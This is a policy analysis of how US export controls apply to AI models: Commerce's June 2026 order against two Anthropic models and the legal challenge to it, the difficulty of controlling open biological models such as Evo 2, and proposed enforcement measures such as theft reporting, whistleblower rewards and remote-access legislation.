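Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the EAR (15 CFR 744.22), allows is-informed letters about items that might go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or support their work. The second, in ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), covers interim controls for emerging technologies.

The military-intelligence rule covers a limited set of countries, while the order covered every foreign person, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a license too. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. BIS has usually written "is-informed" letters about dealings with specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities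 give the risk some factual basis but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Commerce could answer that a narrower order would not have worked because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account that appears to be Canadian. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any useful software sold online.

On the ECRA provision, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress in July that the order had no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process BIS uses for licenses. This doesn't really answer the members, who were asking about a different process.

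It is also unclear what item Lutnick was controlling. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR defines technology, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name any such item.

### Whether a prompt and an answer are an export

Lutnick restricted sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals. His legal case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, but he points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. Such a control might also have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

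To cut off customers, Lutnick had to treat use of the models as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that use is not an export. Customers see only the models' answers, and under BIS's 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release.

The essay addresses Commerce's likely reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which would make access nearly as good as possession. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a conversation with a model a release of the model itself.

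The analogy holds only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can be an export like any other. For customers abroad, the better argument is BIS's position on hosted software. Mayer Brown supports this argument with three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on all three, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, also suggests that BIS lacks authority over remote access, since the bill would otherwise be unnecessary. It is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills merely to confirm an existing power.

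Rozenshtein suggests avoiding this problem by treating the model's answers as the export. If Fable gave a foreign user information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools, that answer could count as technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. This is Commerce's most promising argument, but it supports a control on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign use. A Brazilian who asks Fable for a recipe doesn't receive controlled technology. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

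The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick named the two models rather than their answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet count as potential access at most. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, but he published on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, so he was judging what Commerce could argue rather than what Lutnick had written. The published text makes the authority look somewhat weaker than he supposed.

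The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the EAR's exclusion for published software. That argument seems unlikely to succeed for the models as a whole, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable without making its weights available to anyone.

Treasury would have less trouble than BIS arguing that it can restrict access to a model, because its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

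Under the rules in force in June, ordinary use of a hosted model was probably not an export. BIS has not settled the question since. Its November 2026 rule on remote access requires licenses for chips, so BIS did not have to decide whether using a model is an export.

### The lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to building and running its platform. The company asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

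Legion mainly argues that Lutnick exceeded his statutory authority. It also argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials, but the exemption for such materials limits Treasury's sanctions powers. Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no such exemption. General administrative law won't help Legion much either, because Congress exempted most actions under ECRA from the usual provisions for judicial review. Legion's best chance is probably to persuade the court that ECRA doesn't cover a prompt and an answer.

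The court does not appear to have published a ruling in the case as of early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gives the government a good argument that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the order, and courts don't always let a defendant escape a lawsuit by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct.

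The weak points in Lutnick's legal case did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, then negotiated. A defendant in an ordinary enforcement case would raise those weak points in court, and BIS would have to defend its reading of the law before it could collect a fine.

### Stopping a known company and finding an unknown copy

Lutnick's order required very little from BIS's agents. Kessler told Congress that a different part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for assessing the models' risks. Nobody had to find out who was running Fable, trace copies of it or ask a foreign government for help. Checking compliance was easy because anyone with an account could see that the models were off. The part about Anthropic's foreign employees was harder to verify, since an outsider can't see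 who opens a file at the office, and there is no public sign that BIS tried to verify it.

The order had effects beyond Anthropic's own computers. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC. Anthropic could make that request because it knew which companies offered its models and had contracts with them.

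Few of these advantages would remain once someone outside the developer's control had a copy of the weights.

| What made the June order work | Copy sold to a known foreign customer | Copy held by an unknown thief | Copy posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government knew whom to order | Yes | No | Perhaps the uploader, but few downloaders |
| US authorities could punish disobedience | Sometimes | Only after finding the thief | For very few holders |
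| The recipient had strong reasons to obey | Often | No | Rarely |
| One company could end all access | Only if no other copies exist | No | No |
| Compliance was easy to see | No | No | No |

BIS has the best chance of success when the weights are held by a known foreign customer. It could tell the developer to stop sending updates and threaten to put the customer on the Entity List. If the customer wanted more American products, it might well agree to delete the weights. But BIS couldn't verify the deletion, because an inspector who found no copy on the customer's servers couldn't rule out one on a hard drive elsewhere.

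To enforce the controls against a thief, BIS would first have to discover that a copy of the weights existed. Fable was available for three days before the order. A copy of its weights made during that time would have kept working while Anthropic's paying customers had no access.

A stolen copy would also have been more dangerous than the model Lutnick was worried about. Fable's classifiers run separately from the model, so someone who stole only the weights would not have had them. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, the thief would have had something close to Mythos, apart from any refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights. Anthropic settled the dispute by adding a better classifier to a model it still controlled, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

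Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ...". This is true for companies that host their own models and want to stay in business in the United States. The government may not need to send a letter, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June at the government's request. In August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

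Officials could use the same pressure to prevent a transfer of weights. If BIS learned that a developer planned to send its weights to a foreign partner, an is-informed letter would probably stop the transfer. BIS would also be on much firmer legal ground than in June, because the partner would receive the weights themselves. But BIS would have to learn of the plan before the developer sent them.

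## Biological models from universities and public repositories

The June 2026 order worked because one company ran both models and could switch them off. BIS would rarely have that advantage with biological AI models, which researchers train on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design biological molecules. Universities build most of these models, many would fit on a cheap USB stick, and hundreds are already free to download.

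A model that helps design medicines might also help someone design a toxin or a pathogen, though it is uncertain how close current models are to doing that. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a report by the research organization RAND, said that AI in biology was advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was more concerned about open tools from universities and research institutes than about tools from drug companies, which already restrict access to much of what they make.

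### Many small models

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) has the best recent count, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the details from scientific papers and fully reviewed only 72 models by hand, so its percentages are approximate. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described an earlier version of the data with just over 360 models. Epoch AI has widened its search since then, so the increase doesn't measure how fast the field is growing.

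Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. A model with 3 billion weights typically fits in a 6-gigabyte file, and limits on outbound data don't protect files that small well.

Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and companies. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI could identify the organizations involved, 29 percent were international collaborations. Drug companies may have many more models that they have never described publicly.

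| What developers made available | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Code for training the model | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| Access only through an API | 3.8% |

By this count, developers published the weights of about 275 models. The share with published weights may be higher among the models that matter most for security. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows an earlier index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In that earlier index, 61.5 percent of the tools with the highest potential for misuse were fully open source.

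A control on weights alone would also miss models that other people can rebuild from public code and data. Reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would finish the smallest training run in about four minutes. The largest would take a thousand such chips about a month, which a government could easily afford but few university groups could.

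Even the largest training run used only a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which ECCN 4E091, BIS's old list entry for weights, began to apply. Lowering the threshold to cover biological models would also cover a huge number of harmless models. BIS would probably have to define the controlled models by their abilities, but little is known about those abilities. The online essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a catalogue can list a model's size, openness and safeguards without establishing which security-relevant abilities it has. Epoch AI found that developers reported testing for dangerous abilities in only 2.3 percent of the models.

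BIS could do the testing itself. If a specialist needed a week to test each model, testing 1,196 models would take 23 people a year. In 2025, BIS had 33 technical staff for everything it controls. It could skip testing most of the models after a quick review, but the reviewer would need the right training.

### Evo 2 after its release

Evo 2 is among the largest biological models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released it in February 2025. The developers trained it on 8.8 trillion tokens of DNA data, each a single letter of the genetic code, according to a user's copy of the project's documentation on GitHub, *Evo 2*.

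Epoch AI lists Arc's Evo 2 among the few biology-specific models whose developers assessed the risks before release. Arc also left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of the training data, but Epoch AI warns that further training can undo this kind of safeguard once the weights are public.

Arc's staff published the weights by uploading them to Hugging Face, an American website that hosts AI models. Arc Institute's *evo2_40b* page offers the largest version, with 40 billion weights, as two public files of 41.1 gigabytes each. Nvidia also distributes this version in a ready-to-run software package that it describes as suitable for commercial use. Foreigners can download these weights without anyone needing an export license because of the EAR's exclusion for published material.

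Hugging Face doesn't normally require people to identify themselves before downloading a public model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a developer can require users to request access and share a username and email address. The developer can then see who has access and download a report, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. An email address is weak proof of identity, but it would give an investigator a first lead.

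Without such requests, a developer mainly sees totals. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes daily download counts for organizations on paid plans. Customers on the top plan can buy logs of the time, country and region of each request. These logs replace the user's ID or network address with an irreversible code. Hugging Face may keep the original IDs and addresses for a while, and BIS could subpoena them.

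The download totals are hard to interpret because Hugging Face counts repeat downloads. The largest version of Evo 2 had 1,537 downloads in one month of 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Evo 2* page, and a Hugging Face listing from June 2026 gives a figure of about 3,700. One laboratory that fetches the files every time it starts a job could account for hundreds of downloads.

Others have also made copies outside Hugging Face. Ascend-SACT's *evo2-7b*, a Chinese page from March 2026, explains how to run a version with 7 billion weights on Huawei's AI chips. In the project's tests, the model was almost exactly as accurate on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's H20 and ran at about two-thirds of the speed. The instructions say users in China need a VPN to reach Hugging Face and give the address of a domestic mirror that doesn't require one. Someone who downloads from a mirror may leave no individual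 record with Hugging Face.

OneScience's *Evo2*, downloadable from the Chinese repository ModelScope, is a converted copy of the same version. A simple check for identical files would probably miss it because of the conversion, although OneScience names its source. Both projects seem to be ordinary scientific work, but they put working copies beyond the reach of an American takedown request.

If BIS decided that Evo 2 was dangerous, it could ask Arc, Nvidia and Hugging Face to remove the files, but people could keep using copies they had already downloaded. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public grants every user an irrevocable license to reproduce its contents, and Hugging Face doesn't delete other users' copies when the original account closes.

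BIS would have more influence over the next version. Arc has since released a model with 20 billion weights, which it says matches the largest one at twice the speed. BIS could in principle have sent Arc an is-informed letter before that release, if it had known about the plan and been prepared to defend the letter in court. BIS can also punish an American who knowingly helps a foreign biological weapons program, even if the help involves only published models. But a researcher who posts weights publicly would not normally know if they helped such a program.

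### The case that a few developers matter most

Epoch AI found that companies built a far larger share of the 72 models it classed as notable than of all the models it surveyed. If companies with lawyers and security staff build most of the dangerous models, BIS could deal with them much as it deals with Anthropic and might not need to monitor a thousand laboratories.

The notable models include general-purpose chatbots, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the survey contains about 22 leading chatbots. If all of them are notable, they make up almost a third of the notable models and probably explain much of the companies' lead. Leading university biology laboratories also still publish their best work. In December 2025, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein-design tool about ten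 times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

A better reason to concentrate on a few developers is that many models are built on the same earlier models. About one in five models in the survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of those 253 build on a single family, ESM-2. Controlling a model like that before its release could affect dozens of later ones. ESM-2 is already public, so BIS would have to guess which new model many others will build on.

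Some developers restrict access without an order from BIS. NTI reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or APIs while keeping the weights and data hidden. It adds that limited access may make it harder for outsiders to learn what a model can do. This arrangement is probably still better for BIS, because a hosted service has a known operator the agency can deal with.

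The concentration of downloads on a few websites would also help BIS. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million public models, and the code for running many of them is on GitHub, which is also American. BIS could easily contact both companies, but neither set up its service to enforce export controls. GitHub makes users responsible for the legality of what they share and doesn't offer a way to restrict a repository by country. Having downloads concentrated on a few sites also makes it easy to find a model, download it and post it somewhere else.

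### Foreign researchers and shared computers

Before publication, an illegal transfer is most likely to happen in the laboratory. Suppose a professor, two American students and a Chinese doctoral student train a biological model on a university's computing cluster. The Chinese student can open the weights at any time, and if exporting the weights to China required a license, opening them could be a deemed export.

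Most such laboratories wouldn't need a license, because of an exclusion for fundamental research. This covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, if they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Software and technology that come out of this research are also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. The Chinese student in the example could therefore work on the model without a license as long as the group planned to release it.

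The exclusion can put cautious researchers at a disadvantage. If the group found that its model was dangerous and kept the weights private, the weights might become subject to the EAR, and a license requirement could then apply to the student who had helped train them. A less careful group that published everything would avoid this problem. At present the withheld weights would usually be EAR99, so the student wouldn't need a license, but a new control on biological models would make the group choose between publishing dangerous weights and facing a license requirement.

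Shared clusters make it harder to establish who has opened a file. Several research groups, sometimes from different universities, may use the same machines, and a student may leave weights in a folder that dozens of people can read. Potential access alone isn't a release, so BIS would have to show that a particular foreign person opened or copied the weights, but many clusters don't record every file that users read.

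Two European computing services show how operators handle export rules. NAISS (2026), which provides academic supercomputing in Sweden, limits certain services to users who are in the EU or a few other countries. Users of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, may not use it in ways that break US export restrictions, because its contracts with American suppliers contain those restrictions (LUMI, 2026). A location check would block a login from Beijing, but it wouldn't identify a deemed export, which depends on the person's citizenship or permanent residency. To find deemed exports, an American university, like a company, would have to match its access logs against users' nationalities and know which of the thousands of files on its cluster were controlled.

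### What GAO found at universities

GAO reported in its 2020 audit of universities (GAO-20-394) that the United States had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018. About 540,000 were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, including almost 113,000 doctoral students. Between 2014 and 2018, BIS approved 504 export license applications from American universities, or about 100 a year. The small number suggests that many university researchers have never dealt with BIS, though it is not in itself a sign of lawbreaking, since fundamental research needs no license.

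The auditors visited nine universities and compared their policies with eight elements of a good compliance program. Seven had policies that generally matched the government's guidelines. All nine required researchers to submit proposals to an office that flagged possible export-control problems, and some put controlled data on separate networks. The two that spent the least on research had more weaknesses. Of the nine, four did no risk assessments, four had no compliance manual, and two gave researchers no formal training.

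These results are moderately reassuring about large universities, though nine institutions are too few to represent the country. GAO also relied on officials' descriptions and did not test whether researchers followed the policies. A proposal review would catch a planned project on a controlled pathogen more easily than a model that became worrying halfway through training.

University officials told GAO that government advice often didn't fit their work. One association official recalled a 2015 FBI briefing at which agents asked universities to get in touch if graduate students worked in laboratories late at night. Officials also complained that Defense Department staff misunderstood fundamental research and added publication restrictions to contracts for it. This could matter for biological models, because a university that accepts such a restriction can lose the exclusion for fundamental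 research.

The government has acted on most of GAO's recommendations. Commerce held a session on academic issues at its annual conference in 2020 and produced a brochure for universities in 2021. The Defense Department finished new guidance on fundamental research in August 2025, but as of March 2026 it had not distributed the guidance to the officials who needed it, according to GAO.

In a second audit, published in 2022, GAO found that Commerce had not identified any risk factors for deciding which universities to contact. That June, Commerce chose 20 priority universities and assigned an agent to each. Since September 2024, it has also had a process for reviewing the risk factors every year. Prioritizing some universities is sensible for an agency with so few agents. But 20 is about 7 percent of the 292 research universities from which GAO drew its sample in 2020, and a small laboratory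 at any of the others could train a biological model.

An assigned agent could help a university notice a problem and give its staff someone to call. Past penalties for deemed exports have been too small to make many other universities look harder for problems.

### Controls on laboratory instruments

In January 2025 BIS tried another approach to AI in biology by controlling machines that produce the data. Its *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) created a list entry, ECCN 3A069, for two kinds of instrument. One is the high-parameter flow cytometer, which measures many features of individual cells as they pass through it. The entry covers cytometers with at least 26 detectors or channels and those specially designed for spectral analysis. The other is a type of mass spectrometer designed to analyze proteins without first breaking them into pieces.

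BIS (2025) said in its press release that the cytometers let scientists quickly produce large biological datasets. BIS warned in the rule that countries of concern could use such data to train AI systems for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said the aim was to focus on those countries while letting other scientists keep using the instruments, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

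Exporters need a license to send the instruments to most countries outside a group of close partners, although license exceptions cover some of those sales. BIS reviews license applications for China with a presumption of denial. The rule also requires an export declaration for every shipment to listed riskier countries, whatever the instrument is worth. BIS expected about 1,170 additional licenses a year, more than ten times the number it had been approving for universities.

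The control on cytometers suits BIS's methods much better than a control on weights would. Customs officers can stop a cytometer at a port, and an officer on an end-use check can see whether it is still in the laboratory that bought it. The machine also usually needs spare parts and servicing.

The rule took effect on January 16, 2025 as an interim final rule, with public comments due by March 17. As of December 2026, BIS does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it, so the controls are presumably still in force.

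Epoch AI's survey gives some support to the idea behind the instrument controls, because it found that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. But the most widely used training sources in the survey were public databases, led by the Protein Data Bank, which researchers used for 159 models. The controls don't affect data that anyone can download. They also don't cover DNA sequencing machines, so they would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from training a model like Evo 2.

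## Proposals to strengthen enforcement

The White House has asked Congress to pay for 290 more BIS agents in fiscal 2027, but agents can't investigate a transfer of model weights that nobody tells them about. Most proposals for better enforcement would therefore place obligations on the people who hold the files or the records, or pay them to come forward. The bills among them have little time left, because any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

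| Proposal | Main weakness it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security conditions for storing weights | Detection and evidence | BIS repealed them with the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Duty to report theft | Detection | No general federal duty; a narrow one in California |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Detection | Senators introduced a bill in 2025; apparently not passed |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Evidence | BIS proposed them in 2024 but never finished the rule |
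| Remote Access Security Act | Legal basis and penalties | Passed by the House, apparently still waiting in the Senate |
| Duties on sites that host weights | Detection and evidence | No federal rule |
| FBI leadership | Detection and evidence | Already happens in some cases, without a formal rule |

### Security conditions for storing weights

The storage conditions in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required each foreign facility to meet three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines, whether or not BIS had approved it as a trusted data center.

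Conditions on storing controlled weights can make a theft easier to prove as well as harder to commit. Suppose BIS required anyone storing them to have a second person approve every copy and to keep access logs for five years. If an engineer stole a copy and investigators learned of it three years later, they would still have the logs and a witness.

The rule didn't cover weights that stayed in the United States, although a thief can copy them just as easily there. BIS has authority over exports, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before BIS could set security rules for domestic storage. Companies also didn't have to show BIS that a foreign facility complied before sending weights there, so BIS might have discovered a weak facility only after a theft.

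Finding weak facilities earlier would require inspecting them. If 20 developers kept controlled weights at ten sites each, and two specialists spent two weeks on each site, inspecting all 200 sites once a year would take about 17 full-time specialists. BIS would need computer security experts for this, not more agents. It could instead make developers hire outside auditors, which would cost the government less, but the auditors would depend on the developers for their fees.

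Inspectors would also need to arrive without much warning. In *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the bill, which targets chip smuggling, for allowing "periodic" audits, since people who know when an inspector is coming can move incriminating items first. An illegal copy of model weights is even easier to move than a chip. Poor security is harder to hide, since a company can't easily fake years of consistent access logs in a week.

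Large developers already take many of these precautions, so the extra cost for them would be modest. A university laboratory with a professor and three students might have to hire someone to implement them. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule as too burdensome for American companies, and BIS does not appear to have proposed storage conditions since.

### A duty to report theft

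The EAR generally don't require a developer to tell BIS that someone has stolen its weights. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a Lawfare article, argues that a recent incident during a developer's internal testing showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. Anthropic has proposed treating the unauthorized removal of certain weights as a critical safety incident.

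California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly stolen its weights.

Under a stricter rule, defense contractors must report cyber incidents that affect certain sensitive information to the Defense Department within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. A similar rule for controlled weights would help investigators detect thefts and also secure evidence, because they could ask a cloud provider to preserve an account before the thief emptied it.

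The duty would have to cover unexplained copying as well as confirmed theft, since a company may need weeks to work out what happened. This would produce false alarms. If 15 developers each reported ten unexplained copies a month, the government would receive 1,800 reports a year. Four analysts could do the first review if each report took half a day. BIS would need more agents only if many of the reports led to real cases, and the FBI would probably investigate most of the break-ins.

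Companies may object that a report could leak, alarm their customers or lead BIS to investigate their own compliance. Congress could meet the last objection by barring BIS from using a prompt report as evidence against the victim. A reporting duty would not reveal thefts that developers don't notice, but it is probably the cheapest way for BIS to learn what developers know about thefts.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

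A colleague or the buyer's staff may know about transfers that leave no trace a security team would notice. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and have BIS pay them 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. The bill is aimed mainly at chip smuggling, as its name suggests.

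A reward based on the fine would give people little reason to report some transfers of weights. The maximum fine depends on the price, so the reward for reporting an illegal $50 million sale could reach $30 million, while the reward for reporting a free download of the same weights might be no more than about $112,000, an amount few engineers would risk their careers for. The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. If BIS copied that minimum, it would pay nothing for reporting the free download.

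Congress could solve this by offering a fixed reward for information about controlled weights. The State Department already offers up to $10 million for information on certain foreign government hackers. A similar sum might persuade someone BIS could not reach with a subpoena to come forward, such as an employee of a Chinese company that had received stolen weights.

Rewards would create more work for BIS agents than most of these measures would, because every credible tip needs an investigation. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people. BIS would get far fewer, but its agents are already overloaded, and unless it hired more, it would be paying for tips they had no time to investigate.

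Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It offers no reward, but it could lead employees to report a lapse before a theft occurs. Neither bill appears to have become law.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

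BIS never finished the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based mainly on a January 2021 order, which that revocation didn't affect, so BIS could in principle revive them.

Identity checks would mostly help investigators gather evidence. If someone used a rented server to receive or run stolen weights, agents could subpoena a verified name where they might now find a false one. This would require no extra agents and might save some time. But the proposal wouldn't have required the same checks for American customers, so it would have done little about an American engineer who copied weights to a private account. A foreign buyer could also avoid the checks by renting a server from a Chinese provider or, for many biological models, by using an ordinary workstation.

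Providers would have to turn away some honest customers with poor documents. Even so, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which urges the government to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. That is a good reason to let companies check who uses their hosted models. Such checks do less to stop the use of stolen weights, because the thief no longer needs the developer's service.

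### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of controlled items over a network, as well as their export. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) acknowledges that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. This gap was a weak point in the June 2026 order against Anthropic because the order treated use of a hosted model as an export.

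The U.S. House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access to an item by a foreign person, through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The foreign person doesn't have to be abroad, so a Canadian student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia could be covered.

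The bill was written mainly with chips in mind, but its wording covers any item under ECRA, including software and technology. BIS would still have to decide which models to control. If it did, the bill would give a future order like the one in June a much stronger legal basis. The bill would add little in a case of stolen weights, because sending the weights abroad without a required license is already illegal.

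The bill would also extend ECRA's penalties to remote access. A provider that was merely negligent could face civil liability, though the bill would not change the standard for criminal cases. If BIS treated each unlicensed session as a separate violation, the maximum fine for 1,000 sessions would be about $374 million, though BIS would be unlikely to seek that much. The maximum for a single free download of the weights might be $374,000, even though the download would usually be more dangerous.

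The bill would give BIS no extra staff or money. To enforce it, BIS would need people who could read providers' usage records and work out who was behind an account. More agents would help only if some of them had those skills.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate bill, *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. In mid-2026, when the Senate had not scheduled a vote, the forecasting site 535.fyi gave the House bill a 42 percent chance of becoming law. That chance is presumably lower now, partly because less time remains and partly because BIS acted on its own in November to restrict some remote use of chips.

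Critics worry about the effect on American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that an earlier version of the proposal could unintentionally stifle AI innovation by closing loopholes. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the United States was sending mixed signals about its goals in January 2026, when Congress was moving to restrict remote access while the administration was reopening sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

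### Chokepoints for open models

None of these measures would recover weights that a developer had published. Joe Khawam, who according to Just Security advised on export controls as a State Department lawyer, argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that most users depend on and that the government can reach. Under Khawam's approach, the government would not chase individual copies. A control might work at four points between an open model's training and its use: the developer, the hosting site, the chips that run the model and the people who help others use it.

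Before release, the developer is the best of these, because it is usually the only party with the weights. BIS would have to know about the release in advance. The EAR set a mild precedent by requiring people who publish certain encryption source code to email its internet address to BIS and the National Security Agency. BIS could ask for a similar notice a month before the release of certain models. Sending an email is a small burden, but the notice would be of little use unless BIS acted on it, and BIS would need technical staff to test the models.

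Hosting sites can act when someone uploads a model, so BIS could require them to record who uploads and downloads certain weights, remove stolen files quickly and compare new uploads with digital fingerprints supplied by developers. The comparison would have to match files even after small changes, and even a good one would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 2 million public models on Hugging Face, staff would have 2,000 false alarms to review.

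BIS would also need to narrow the published exclusion, since most uploads are currently outside its authority. A broader objection, published in Just Security, is that controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks. This objection is strongest against identity checks on every download. A duty to remove stolen weights and save the uploader's records would not affect ordinary open models, and hosting sites could do most of the work without BIS agents.

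Chips are a more useful chokepoint for training the largest models than for running them. Thirty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, though running the model would take somewhat more chips. A foreign laboratory could therefore run even a stolen model of that size while staying well below the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, roughly 760 H100s, although it couldn't serve millions of users with so few chips.

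The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether exported chips had been diverted. Rehman reported in November that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December. BIS could use the verification to learn where a chip is, but not which model it is running.

The last possible chokepoint is help from Americans after a model is public. BIS can already punish Americans who knowingly assist a foreign biological weapons program. Agents would have to find and prove each case, so of the approaches to open models, this one most clearly requires more agents. It also covers far fewer people than a control on publication would.

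The White House opposes broad controls on open models. Michael Kratsios, its chief science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the United States was against export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). R Street's *Model Panic* argues that developers in cities such as Jakarta and Nairobi will use whatever models are available, and these are increasingly Chinese. American controls would then drive users away from American companies without denying anyone the capability. That argument is persuasive for general-purpose models with close Chinese rivals, but would not apply to a dangerous biological model that nobody else had built. R Street also notes that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models, which would weaken the argument further.

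### The First Amendment objection

A rule requiring a license to publish weights could also violate the First Amendment. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. That presumption protects weights only if they are speech.

One essay in Lawfare argues that large language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The essay accepts that its argument is contestable. The argument is harder to make for a model trained only on DNA, which nobody wrote to express anything.

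Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a limit on transmitting weights targets what the weights do rather than what they express. It notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code, which is far more expressive than weights. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

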